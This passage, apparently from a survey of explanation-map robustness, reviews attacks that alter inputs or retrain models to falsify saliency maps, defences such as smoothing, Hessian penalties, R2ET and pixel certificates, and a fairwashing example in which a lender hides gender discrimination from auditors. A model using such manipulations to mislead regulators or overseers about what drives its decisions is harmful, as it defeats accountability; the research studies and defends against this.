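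If the Hessian is small everywhere, two nearby inputs have similar gradients, however long the route between them along S is. This weakens Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 conclusion that two similar inputs can have drastically different maps because the route along S can be much longer than the straight line between them. The long route matters only where the Hessian is also large, or where the gradient is so short that a small change can greatly alter its direction.

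In the two-input network with β = 100, H* is 35.4, so the limit on the gradient's change is 5.0, and the actual change is 1.40. With β = 1, the limit is 0.050 and the actual change is 0.035.

The Hessian has to be small along the whole path, not only at the image itself. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) estimates the largest change in the gradient within a given radius as the radius times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the starting point. This first-order approximation treats the Hessian as constant nearby. At A, with β = 100, it gives 0.09, about a fifteenth of the actual change, because A lies on a nearly straight stretch of the curve and the bends are farther along the path.

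Most of the networks under attack use ReLU, which is the limit of softplus as β goes to infinity. Both bounds become infinite in that limit, so an appendix to the 2020 paper treats ReLU separately. Its example is the two-input network above with ReLU, rotated by 45°. The surface now consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. In the coordinates used here, the gradient is (1, 0) on the piece containing A, (1, 1) on the diagonal and (0, 1) on the piece containing B, and it changes only at the two kinks. For larger ReLU networks, Dombrowski and colleagues give a bound that depends on the number of kinks along the path and the size of the weights.

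### What the argument establishes

All of these bounds are upper limits, so a high one does not show that an attack exists. In the two-input network, for example, both entries of the gradient stay between 0 and 1 however large β becomes, so an attacker can never reach a target map with a negative score, even though the limit grows to infinity. The 2019 paper proves that a smaller β lowers the limit if the weights stay the same, which is weaker than its claim that a smaller β "provably" increases robustness. The weights matter because a softplus with β = 100 is identical to one with β = 1 whose input is multiplied by 100 and whose output is divided by 100. A network with a low β and large weights can therefore bend as sharply as one with a high β and smaller weights. In practice this seems to matter less, since networks trained with different values of β in the 2020 experiments had weights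 of similar size.

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues inferred curvature from the success of the attack rather than measuring it. The inference is sound for a softplus network, because the later bound can also be used to find a minimum Hessian norm. If the gradient changes by 1.40 over a distance of 0.14, the norm must reach at least 9.9 somewhere in between. But the inference is close to a restatement, since a large Hessian means that the gradient changes quickly. The theory is more useful for linking curvature to β and the weights, which a developer can control.

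The 2020 paper reports measurements for small image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without any penalty on large weights, the Hessian norm was 504 for a network with β = 10 and 59 for one with β = 1. Both had an accuracy of 85.6%. When Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to the images, the correlation between the old and new gradient maps was 0.34 for the first network and 0.61 for the second, as the theory predicts. However, a third network, trained with β = 5 and a heavy penalty on large weights, had a correlation of only 0.65, even though its Hessian norm was 5.3, eleven times smaller than the second network's. This is probably because the penalty also shortened the gradient, and a short gradient changes direction more easily. The 2019 theorem accounts for this through c, but the Hessian norm alone does not. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

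The size of the step also matters, and an invisible change to a picture can be a large step because the distance in these bounds combines the changes to every pixel. With values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image by 12.2. The same change moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 49 times fewer values, by 1.7. This helps explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found the smaller images harder to attack.

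Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated the effect of the number of features with a network that has one set of weights followed by a nonlinearity, g(w · x). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the same form to derive limits for the gradient and for Integrated Gradients. This model is too simple to show how an attack redirects a map, because its gradient is always a multiple of w. Changing the input can make all the scores larger or smaller but never moves relevance from one feature to another. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the direction that changes this model's map most is the one that changes its prediction most. In deeper networks the two directions differ, and an attacker needs that difference to change the map while keeping the output. The researchers measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be at right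 angles.

The theorems cover only gradients, but the attack also worked on LRP, whose rules do not directly use the second derivative of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues expected similar results to hold for LRP but left the proof to later work. Their noise test suggests that LRP behaves differently. On the same unprotected network with the same noise, the average correlation between the old and new maps was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.91 for LRP. LRP is therefore fairly steady under random noise but still vulnerable to a targeted attack, and the geometric account does not yet explain why.

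Some explanation methods for transformers use the model's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each part of the input, as the map. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) treat the Hessian as the right measure for gradient maps but argue that it does not govern attention maps. Attention weights normally sum to one, and the stability of the map depends on how far the model can concentrate them on a few places, because that leaves more room to move them elsewhere. In their experiments, training methods that made gradient maps steadier often failed to help attention maps. They also note that vision transformers already use a smooth activation instead of ReLU. The single-step attack by Pesce and colleagues nevertheless moved the DeepLIFT SHAP maps of a vision transformer further than those of ResNet-18,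 so the kinks in ReLU can't be the only cause of fragile maps.

### Is the method or the model at fault?

When two nearly identical images get very different maps, researchers disagree about whether to blame the explanation method or the network.

One argument holds the model responsible for the difference between the maps, because each map correctly describes the gradient at its own point. At A, with β = 100, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by almost 0.01, while raising x₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.0001. The map (0.993, 0.007) describes this accurately, and the reversed map is just as accurate at B. Any method that gave both points the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the difference to the network. Like the surname network, a decision tree described in *ExSum* (2022) can treat two nearly identical inputs in entirely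 different ways, so a correct explanation should change abruptly between them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes this as an inevitable trade-off when the model is too sensitive, and cites a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models have more robust explanations.

Experiments also support this. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks that better resist ordinary adversarial examples have saliency maps that look more like the input image. The explanation method was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the model. But the paper measured resemblance to the image, which makes a map more plausible without showing that it is more faithful.

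The objection to the method is that a gradient is accurate over too small a distance to answer the reader's question. At A, the map gives x₂ almost no relevance, yet raising x₂ by 0.1 doubles the output from 0.05 to 0.10, about 75 times the increase that the gradient predicts. If nobody can notice a change of 0.1, a reader will assume that the explanation holds over at least that distance, which it does not. Yeh and colleagues formalize this objection with an infidelity measure, under which the gradient is the best explanation only in the limit where the changes to single features shrink to zero. They also found that moderate smoothing made maps both steadier and more faithful in most cases. This suggests that the sudden changes in a map are not always faithful to the model, because smoothing away faithful changes should have made the map less faithful.

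Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue similarly in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that maps should be steady, because an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. They altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the network's probability for the correct breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map still changed markedly. They also found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based methods. These differences, like the gap between the gradient and LRP under noise, can't come from the model alone, because each method was applied to the same model. However, a steadier method isn't necessarily better. Guided Backpropagation came second to LRP in the noise test, with a correlation of 0.78, but it is also the method whose maps persisted when all the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

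Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters only for some images. A developer looking for faults needs to see the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to understand both the classifier and what it classifies needs to see the features the classifier uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

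Most of the dispute seems to be about which function the map should describe, since the two sides agree about the network's derivatives. Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives the exact gradient of a different model, the original blurred with the same noise. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) likewise treats Grad-CAM and LRP as methods that explain a smoother stand-in for the model. A sharp map describes the real network over a tiny distance, while a smooth one describes an approximation over a larger distance. An attacker can exploit a sharp map without making it inaccurate, by choosing a nearby input where the accurate gradient will mislead the reader.

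*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that an attribution method whose maps change continuously with the input cannot always show a person which change would help them get a different decision. Suppose a person's score is x² and they want to raise it. If x is slightly above zero, the easiest way is to increase x, and if it is slightly below, to decrease it. A continuous map that points the right way on both sides has to pass through zero between them. Integrated Gradients gives the feature no relevance at x = 0, although moving in either direction would raise the score.

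## Smoothing and other defences against manipulated inputs

If sharp bends in the function a network computes let an attacker redirect its explanation maps, a defender can try to smooth out those bends. Anyone with the weights, including an auditor, can compute the map from a smoother version of the model and leave the deployed model unchanged. The developer can instead train the deployed model to bend less, but only the developer can do this, and it may reduce accuracy.

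### Smoothing only the explanation

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the user runs the usual explanation method on a copy that has the same weights and replaces every ReLU with a low-β softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well. The attacker makes the same replacement when searching for a manipulated input, but with a higher β.

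SmoothGrad, a method from 2017 for cleaning up noisy saliency maps, adds random noise to the input N times and averages the N gradients:

h(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇g(x − εᵢ)

For other explanation methods, the user averages N maps of that kind instead.

β-smoothing and SmoothGrad can produce the same scores on the two-input network from the previous section, now with ReLU. Without smoothing, its gradient map is (1, 0) at A = (0.05, −0.05) and (0, 1) at B = (−0.05, 0.05). β-smoothing with β = 1 restores the softplus version's nearly equal scores, (0.512, 0.488) and (0.488, 0.512), so an attacker who moves the input from A to B barely changes the map. SmoothGrad reaches the same scores by sampling. With bell-shaped noise that has a standard deviation of about 1.8, x₁ is positive in 51.2% of the noisy copies of A. The gradient for x₁ is 1 in those copies and 0 in the others, so its average is 0.512.

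Dombrowski and colleagues proved a link between the two methods for a network with a single layer, g(x) = ReLU(wᵀx):

E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_{β/‖w‖}(x)

The left side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples. The right side is the gradient of the softplus version, with a sharpness of β divided by the length of w. The noise has the density

p_β(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))²

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Averaging this slope over noise added to the input gives the probability that the noisy input is positive. For this density, that probability equals the slope of the softplus.

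The density resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β (the paper calls this number the variance). SmoothGrad normally uses Gaussian noise, so the match is close but not exact. The proof also requires the noise to have this density along the direction of w. If each feature gets independent noise with this density, this condition holds only when w has a single nonzero entry, as it does for each ReLU in the two-input network.

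There is no such theorem for deeper networks, where SmoothGrad blurs the whole function once, at the input, and β-smoothing blurs every neuron separately. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the two methods' maps still look similar. β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and users typically average 10 to 50 copies.

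Both defences undid manipulations when the attacker had not expected them. As β fell, the map of the altered image correlated less with the attacker's target and more with the original map. Lowering β worked for all six explanation methods, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with 100 targeted attacks each on the plain, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed versions of the gradient and LRP maps. On all three similarity measures, the smoothed maps were mostly further from the target than the plain maps, even though the images had changed by as much or more. The two defences gave similar protection, and β-smoothing also helped with the other four explanation methods.

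The paper calls the smoothed maps "substantially more robust" but shows the results only as plots, without averages or a success rate. The attack on β-smoothed maps also ran for only 500 steps in most cases, compared with 1,500 for plain maps and SmoothGrad. This may have made β-smoothing look more robust than it is, although the size of the image changes suggests that the attack was not much weaker.

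Other defences also leave the model unchanged. Rieger and Hansen, cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, found that combining several explanation methods often makes the result harder to manipulate. Another defence projects the explanation map onto the data manifold, the surface near which real data lie, though it is mainly used against altered models.

### Does a smoothed map explain the right model?

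The main objection to smoothing is that the map describes the smoothed function instead of the deployed network. At A, the ReLU network's output does not change with x₂ until x₂ has risen by 0.05, yet the smoothed map gives x₂ nearly half the relevance. If x₂ were a field on a loan form, an applicant who raised it by 0.01 because of this map would gain nothing.

The substitute network may not make the same predictions as the real one. For an input of 0, ReLU outputs 0 but softplus with β = 1 outputs 0.69, and such differences can build up from layer to layer. The 2019 paper does not report how often the two networks choose the same class.

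The smoothed map describes larger changes more accurately than the exact gradient does. Suppose someone raises and lowers each feature by 1, starting from A. The ReLU network's output then changes by an average of 0.525 per unit of x₁ and 0.475 per unit of x₂. The smoothed map, (0.512, 0.488), is close to these averages, while the exact gradient, (1, 0), is not. This fits Yeh and colleagues' results on moderate smoothing. A smoothed map can therefore be a sound description of the deployed model, but the reader has to know how much smoothing was applied.

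As smoothing increases and β approaches zero, the slope of each softplus stops depending on the input, so the gradient map becomes the same for every input. An attacker could not change such a map, but it would be as uninformative as the constant map (0, 1, 0) for the loan applicants. When choosing β, the user therefore has to consider resistance to attack and also check how well the map predicts the deployed network's behaviour, which the 2019 paper does not test.

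### Training a network that bends less

Training a network to be smooth avoids this objection, because the map describes the model in use. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tested three ways to do this: weight decay, softplus training and Hessian minimisation.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

w → w − α(∂L₀/∂w + λw)

Here L₀ is the ordinary training loss, α is the step size and λ sets the strength of the shrinking. Developers have long used weight decay to help networks perform better on new data. Softplus training uses the smoother softplus activation instead of ReLU from the start.

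A bound on the Hessian explains why both should help. Take a fully connected network with L layers and weight matrices W⁽¹⁾ to W⁽ᴸ⁾. If the slope of its activation never exceeds s₁ and the slope changes at a rate of at most s₂, then

‖H‖ ≤ Σₘ ( ‖W⁽¹⁾‖² ⋯ ‖W⁽ᵐ⁾‖² · ‖W⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ ) · s₁^(L+m−2) · s₂

where m runs from 1 to L. For softplus, s₁ is 1 and s₂ is β/4, so halving β halves the bound. The weights have a much stronger effect, since each term multiplies at least L + 1 of their norms. In a network with six layers, halving every norm makes the bound at least 128 times smaller.

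The bound correctly predicts that weight decay lowers the Hessian norm, but it is little guide to the size of the reduction. In the experiments with β = 10, strong weight decay (λ = 0.005) reduced the average weight norm from 30.0 to 4.8 and the Hessian norm from 504 to 9.5, a factor of 53. The bound would have fallen by a factor of several hundred thousand if all six layers had shrunk equally.

Hessian minimisation adds the squared norm to the training loss, with a weight ζ:

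L = L₀ + ζ Σₓ ‖H(x)‖²

Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass for every input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it instead. They draw a vector v of independent standard normal numbers and use the fact that

‖H‖² = E[‖Hv‖²]

For example, if H has a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then Hv = (av₁, bv₂). Its squared length averages a² + b², the squared norm of H. The product Hv is the gradient of v · ∇g, so computing it takes only one more backward pass. With a single random vector, the estimate was off by about 6% on average, and averaging over a batch of images reduces the error further. Like the attack on the maps, this method works only with a smooth activation such as softplus.

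Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 versions of a small image network on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the test images and measured the correlation (PCC) between the old and new gradient maps. These results are for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

| Training | Accuracy | Hessian norm | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no protection | 85.8% | n/a | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay (λ = 0.0005) | 88.6% | n/a | 0.45 |
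| ReLU, strong weight decay (λ = 0.01) | 81.4% | n/a | 0.64 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005), softplus (β = 10) | 88.8% | 91.7 | 0.49 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005), softplus (β = 0.5) | 85.4% | 16.8 | 0.67 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005), softplus (β = 10), ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 17.7 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005), softplus (β = 10), ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005), softplus (β = 10), ζ = 10⁻² | 82.7% | 0.4 | 0.90 |

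Combining all three works best. The network with ζ = 10⁻⁴ is slightly more accurate than the unprotected one, because moderate weight decay improves accuracy. But it is 2.3 points less accurate than the same network without the Hessian penalty, which is the fairer comparison for a developer who would use weight decay anyway. Raising ζ to 10⁻² lowers accuracy by another 3.8 points and barely improves the maps.

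Other explanation methods also benefit. Between the unprotected network and the one with ζ = 10⁻⁶, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient × input, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP.

### Why noise is a weak test

The 2020 paper calls its noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but the noise was not chosen to change the map. The appendix repeats the experiments with two other kinds of noise but does not test an optimised attack. Laplace noise gave similar results, while softplus and Hessian minimisation helped less against noise that turns a few random pixels black or white.

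An attack can change a gradient map much more than random noise of the same length does. To a first approximation, a small change δ to the input changes the map by Hδ, where H is the Hessian. When δ is Gaussian noise, the average squared length of Hδ is proportional to ‖H‖², which Hessian minimisation penalises, so a test with noise measures almost exactly what the defence optimises. An attacker would instead look for the direction in which Hδ is longest. With 3,072 input values, a change in that direction can affect the map up to 55 times as much as typical noise of the same length (√3,072 ≈ 55). This worst case arises when all the curvature lies in one direction. If the curvature were equal in all directions, the attacker would gain nothing by choosing one. Correlations under noise do not show which case applies.

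*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested the same kinds of training against deliberate attacks. The attacker tries to push the k most relevant features out of the top k while keeping the predicted class and staying within a fixed distance of the original input. The score is the share of those features that remain in the top k.

Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that tries to maximise the squared distance between the old and new maps. Its results were misleading, because the distance between two maps does not reliably show how many top features they share. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, this attack left 81% of the top 50 features in place in an unprotected model, while the ranking attack left only 46%. In one image example, an altered map shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with the original, while another that was further from the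 original shared 92%.

### A defence that protects the ranking

Chen and colleagues designed a training method, R2ET, around this observation. For two features i and j, the gap is the difference between their scores:

gap(x, i, j) = hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)

An attacker who wants j to overtake i has to bring this gap below zero. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change is enough, and if they are 0.80 and 0.20 it takes a much larger one. The "thickness" of a ranking is the average gap along straight lines from x to nearby inputs. Computing it during training would require many samples, so R2ET uses a cheaper substitute, which widens the gaps at x and keeps the Hessian small:

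L = L₀ − λ₁ Σ gap(x, i, j) + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖

The sum covers every pair of one top-k feature and one feature outside the top k. Setting λ₁ = 0 gives a form of Hessian minimisation, and setting λ₂ = 0 leaves only the gaps. A faster variant, R2ET-mm, includes only pairs near the top-k boundary.

The table shows the percentage of the top k features that survived the ranking attack. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are datasets of tabular personal data (on income, bank customers and reoffending). k is 8 for these three datasets and 50 for the other two.

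| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| R2ET without the Hessian term | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
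| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 78.0 | 58.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the Hessian penalty improved results against a deliberate attack by more than ten points. Softplus improved them by less than one point and weight decay did not help, although both had clearly improved the maps in the noise tests. On the personal data, however, softplus did by far the best, and the Hessian penalty did slightly worse than no protection.

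The comparison with the 2020 results is inexact because Chen and colleagues used a different network for CIFAR-10 and estimated the Hessian along a single direction, the sign of the gradient, rather than random ones. But the estimate can't fully explain the poor results on personal data, because an exact Hessian penalty also did worse than no protection on Bank and COMPAS. Scores on these tables are high partly because the tables have few features. COMPAS has only 16 in this experiment, so two random sets of eight would share half their members on average.

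R2ET has the clearest advantage on ADHD. On CIFAR-10, its best variant beat the Hessian penalty by less than one point. The best variant also differs by dataset. On Bank, the full method did worse than no protection, while the version without the Hessian term kept every top feature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R2ET doesn't always produce the thickest rankings, because it optimises only a substitute for thickness.

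The paper's title calls these explanations "provable", but its theorems do not guarantee that a particular map will survive an attack. One theorem limits the number of steps after which a certain attack algorithm has either swapped two features or failed. Wider gaps raise this limit, but an attack can always finish sooner. Another result gives a lower bound on the thickness:

gap(x, i, j) − (ε/2) · ‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖

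where ε is the largest change allowed and Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian. Like Wang and colleagues' estimate, the bound uses the Hessian only at x and can miss bends further away. In the two-input softplus network with β = 100, it says that the average gap on the way from A to B is at least 0.92. In fact the two scores trade places halfway and the average gap is 0.

Adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training example and trains on the result, is a more direct alternative to R2ET. Chen and colleagues prove that the R2ET loss is equivalent to one form of adversarial training, but R2ET doesn't require running the attacks. Adversarial training did poorly in their experiments, with 61.6% on CIFAR-10, but they used a fast version with a one-step attack, which is known to be unstable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training against ordinary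 attacks makes saliency maps sparser and steadier under Gaussian noise, but finds that they are sometimes brittle. It therefore adds a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps during training. People in a user study found the resulting explanations more sufficient and more trustworthy, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

All these comparisons assume that a map should stay the same when the input changes slightly. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests largely ignore changes in the model's output. If the output has changed, a change in the map may be justified, and the test result then reflects a weakness of the network rather than of the explanation method. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs and use a generative network to produce inputs that meet it. Their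 objection applies to the noise tests of 2020, because the noise also lowered the networks' accuracy somewhat.

### Certificates for single pixels

A certificate is a guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter some property of the map, whatever attack produces it. According to Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, the first certificates for explanation maps came from Levine, Singla and Feizi in 2019. They guaranteed a minimum overlap between the top k pixels before and after an attack. A single number for the whole image does not tell a reader which pixels to rely on, so Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately:

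1. Choose a percentage K and reduce the map to two labels, 1 for pixels in the top K% and 0 for the rest.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, and compute the two-label map. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Certify a pixel as 1 if it gets that label with a probability above a threshold τ, and as 0 if it gets that label with a probability above τ. The 100 samples have to support this with 99.9% confidence.
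4. Abstain on all other pixels.

The guarantee holds for any change to the image that is shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With the default values, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If a pixel has label 1 in at least 75% of the cloud, a shift shorter than R cannot bring that share below 50%, so the majority label stays the same. Strictly, the share may still fall below 75%, in which case the method would abstain on that pixel in the altered image, but it would not certify the opposite label. This is useful to someone who sees only the altered image. If a pixel is certified there, the original image had the same majority label, provided that the attacker's change was shorter than R.

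The certificate in a "certified explanation" applies only to a pixel's label in the smoothed, two-label map. It does not cover the pixel's score, its rank within the top K%, or the map that the explanation method gives without noise. It also does not establish whether the pixel mattered to the model.

The certified radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a change of that length can alter at most 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, each by one step. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues can move such an image by 12.2, about 120 times the radius, so the certificate would not cover them.

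More noise gives a larger radius, but the labels then vary more and the method abstains more often. Anani and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, τ = 0.95, and could certify nothing because 100 samples are too few for it. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95% has a 0.6% chance of getting the same label in all 100 copies. That is above the permitted error of 0.1%, so even 100 identical labels are not enough evidence to certify a pixel.

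The default settings require 100 maps for each image. RISE, a black-box method that hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, needs 6,000 predictions for a single map, so a certified RISE map needs 600,000. Because this takes so much computation, Anani and colleagues limited their evaluation to 100 images.

The tests covered 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers. When the methods assigned relevance directly to the input pixels, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels. The gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation had almost none, so the procedure gives no guarantee for most pixels in their explanations.

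The gradient and Guided Backpropagation did far better when applied to the last layer that still has a spatial layout. On ResNet-18, nearly every pixel received a certificate, but the maps were an almost constant grid. To test whether the maps were informative, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into one image and checked how many of the certified top pixels fell in the photograph of the class being explained. These two methods did no better than chance, whereas RISE and LRP did well. A certificate can therefore protect a map that was already worthless, as can a β too close to zero.

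A deletion test did not detect this. Removing the certified top pixels of the grid-like maps sharply lowered the model's confidence, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues think the grid pattern itself disrupted the prediction.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list as an open question whether a map can be certified to change only by a bounded amount under every small change to the input. They also point out that SmoothGrad enforces stability only on average. The pixel certificates are narrower and cover labels instead of scores.

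A certified distance of 0.10 has no obvious meaning for text and program code, because an attacker replaces whole words or instructions. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) counts modified features instead. It explains models that combine predictions from many random subsets of the input, and reports a certified detection rate for different numbers of modified features. It also tests the explanations on adversarial attacks, backdoor attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety rules. In its examples, the explanation highlights the harmful request hidden in a longer prompt.

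## Changing the explanation by changing the model

A supplier who controls the model can change it once and get false explanation maps for all later inputs, whereas an attacker who alters inputs has to run a new search for every image. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues explain why in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Real data occupy only a small part of the input space. Training and testing determine how a model behaves in that part, but explanation methods also depend on its behaviour elsewhere, which a supplier can change without affecting predictions on real data.

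### A lender with a redundant field

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled so that the highest is 1). The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the score depends almost entirely on gender. The bank turns the score into a probability of approval with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Anyone who computes the gradient of the score gets (0.9, 0.1) and can see the discrimination.

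The bank then adds a third field, taxes paid. Everyone pays 40% of their income, so for every applicant

0.4 × income − taxes = 0

The bank can multiply this zero by any number and add it to the score. If it multiplies by 1,000, the weights on gender, income and taxes change from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to

(0.9, 0.1 + 400, −1000) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

A woman with the highest income has the values (−1, 1, 0.4). The original model gives her −0.9 + 0.1 + 0 = −0.8, and the manipulated model gives her −0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = −0.8. Both models put her chance of approval at 31%. A man with the same income gets a score of 1.0 from both, which is a chance of 73%. The woman's explanation maps, however, are very different:

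| Map | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient, manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Gradient × input, original model | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, manipulated model | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 |

Anders and colleagues rescale each map so that its absolute values add up to 1. On this scale, the manipulation reduces gender's share of the gradient map from 90% to 0.06%. LIME would give a similar result if it varied the three fields independently, because a linear fit to the model's scores would recover the manipulated weights.

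The bank can't remove the 0.9, because some men and women have the same income and their scores still have to differ by 1.8. It can only make the other two numbers large enough that gender looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues first tested this on two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they used artificial applicants instead. The substitution does not change a linear model's gradient map.

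### The theorem for curved data

The applicants in this example all lie on a flat plane in a space with three dimensions. Photographs do not lie on a plane, but many researchers assume that they lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold S, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Suppose that S has d dimensions and that the input has D features. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier g with bounded derivatives and any target map hᵗ, there is another classifier g̃ with

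g̃(x) = g(x) and MSE(∇g̃(x), hᵗ(x)) ≤ d/D

for every x on S. The two classifiers therefore have the same training, validation and test error, while the gradient map of the second one is close to the target if d is much smaller than D.

The proof constructs the new classifier in four steps.

1. Around each point of S, choose coordinates in which S is flat. The first d coordinates run along S, and the other D − d are zero everywhere on S.
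2. Near that point, define a function that adds a term to g for each direction leading away from S:

   F(x) = g(x₁, …, x_d) + Σᵢ hᵗᵢ xᵢ, with i from d + 1 to D

On S every xᵢ in the sum is zero, so the output is unchanged, but the slope in direction i is now hᵗᵢ, the score that the attacker wants. The attacker then blends these local functions into one, using smooth weights that add up to 1 at every point. Because the local functions all have the same value at any given point of S, blending them preserves the outputs there, and it also preserves the chosen slopes. The new gradient can therefore differ from the target only in the d entries along S. If no entry differs by more than 1, the sum of the squared differences is at most d, and the average over all D entries is at most d/D.

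The loan model is a special case, in which the added term is 1,000 times a quantity that is zero on the plane.

The limit of 1 in the last step holds because Anders and colleagues rescale the model's map and the target so that all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Their appendix divides by C, the largest possible derivative, but this only puts the scores between −1 and 1, which would give a bound of 4d/D. Dividing by 2C gives the stated bound.

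Because of this rescaling, two maps can look different even when d/D is small. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Anders and colleagues use d = 30 and D = 784, which gives a bound of 0.038. If most scores in the target are below 0.19 in absolute value, even a map of zeros could meet that bound.

The bound also depends on the choice of coordinates. It holds if the limit of ±0.5 applies to the scores along and across S, but the theorem states the limit for the original features, such as pixels. Suppose S is a straight line along which all the pixels brighten together, every pixel has a gradient of 0.5, and the attacker wants −0.5 everywhere. In this extreme case, the whole difference lies along S, where the slope is fixed, so the error is at least 1 even though d/D is tiny. But if the target is unrelated to the direction of S, only about d/D of the squared difference lies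 along S, and the bound describes the situation well.

The theorem also covers gradient × input and a simple form of LRP, but not Integrated Gradients. It proves only that a suitable smooth function exists, so experiments are needed to determine whether a supplier can train an ordinary network to approximate it.

### Manipulated image classifiers

The first experiments came before the theorem. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three trained ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and continued training them with the loss

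L = classification loss + λ × explanation penalty

They tried four penalties. The first pushes the relevance into a fixed region, such as the frame of the picture. The second lowers the highest scores and the third moves the centre of mass, as Ghorbani's attacks on inputs were designed to do. The fourth, which they call active fooling, swaps the maps of two classes, so the map for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine and vice versa. They built composite pictures containing both objects for this penalty.

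The manipulation worked across the ImageNet validation set, not just on the images used in training. It lowered the accuracy of the model's first choice by about two percentage points, and accuracy when any of its top five choices counted as correct by about one point. A model trained to falsify one method's maps often also falsified those of other methods. Grad-CAM was among the methods affected, although it had passed the tests with random weights.

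In another example from Heo and colleagues, LRP showed that a classifier trained on income data relied heavily on race and sex. They trained it further with a penalty on those two scores, after which the LRP map no longer showed this reliance and accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who received only the second model would not have the original map for comparison.

Anders and colleagues changed the first part of the loss:

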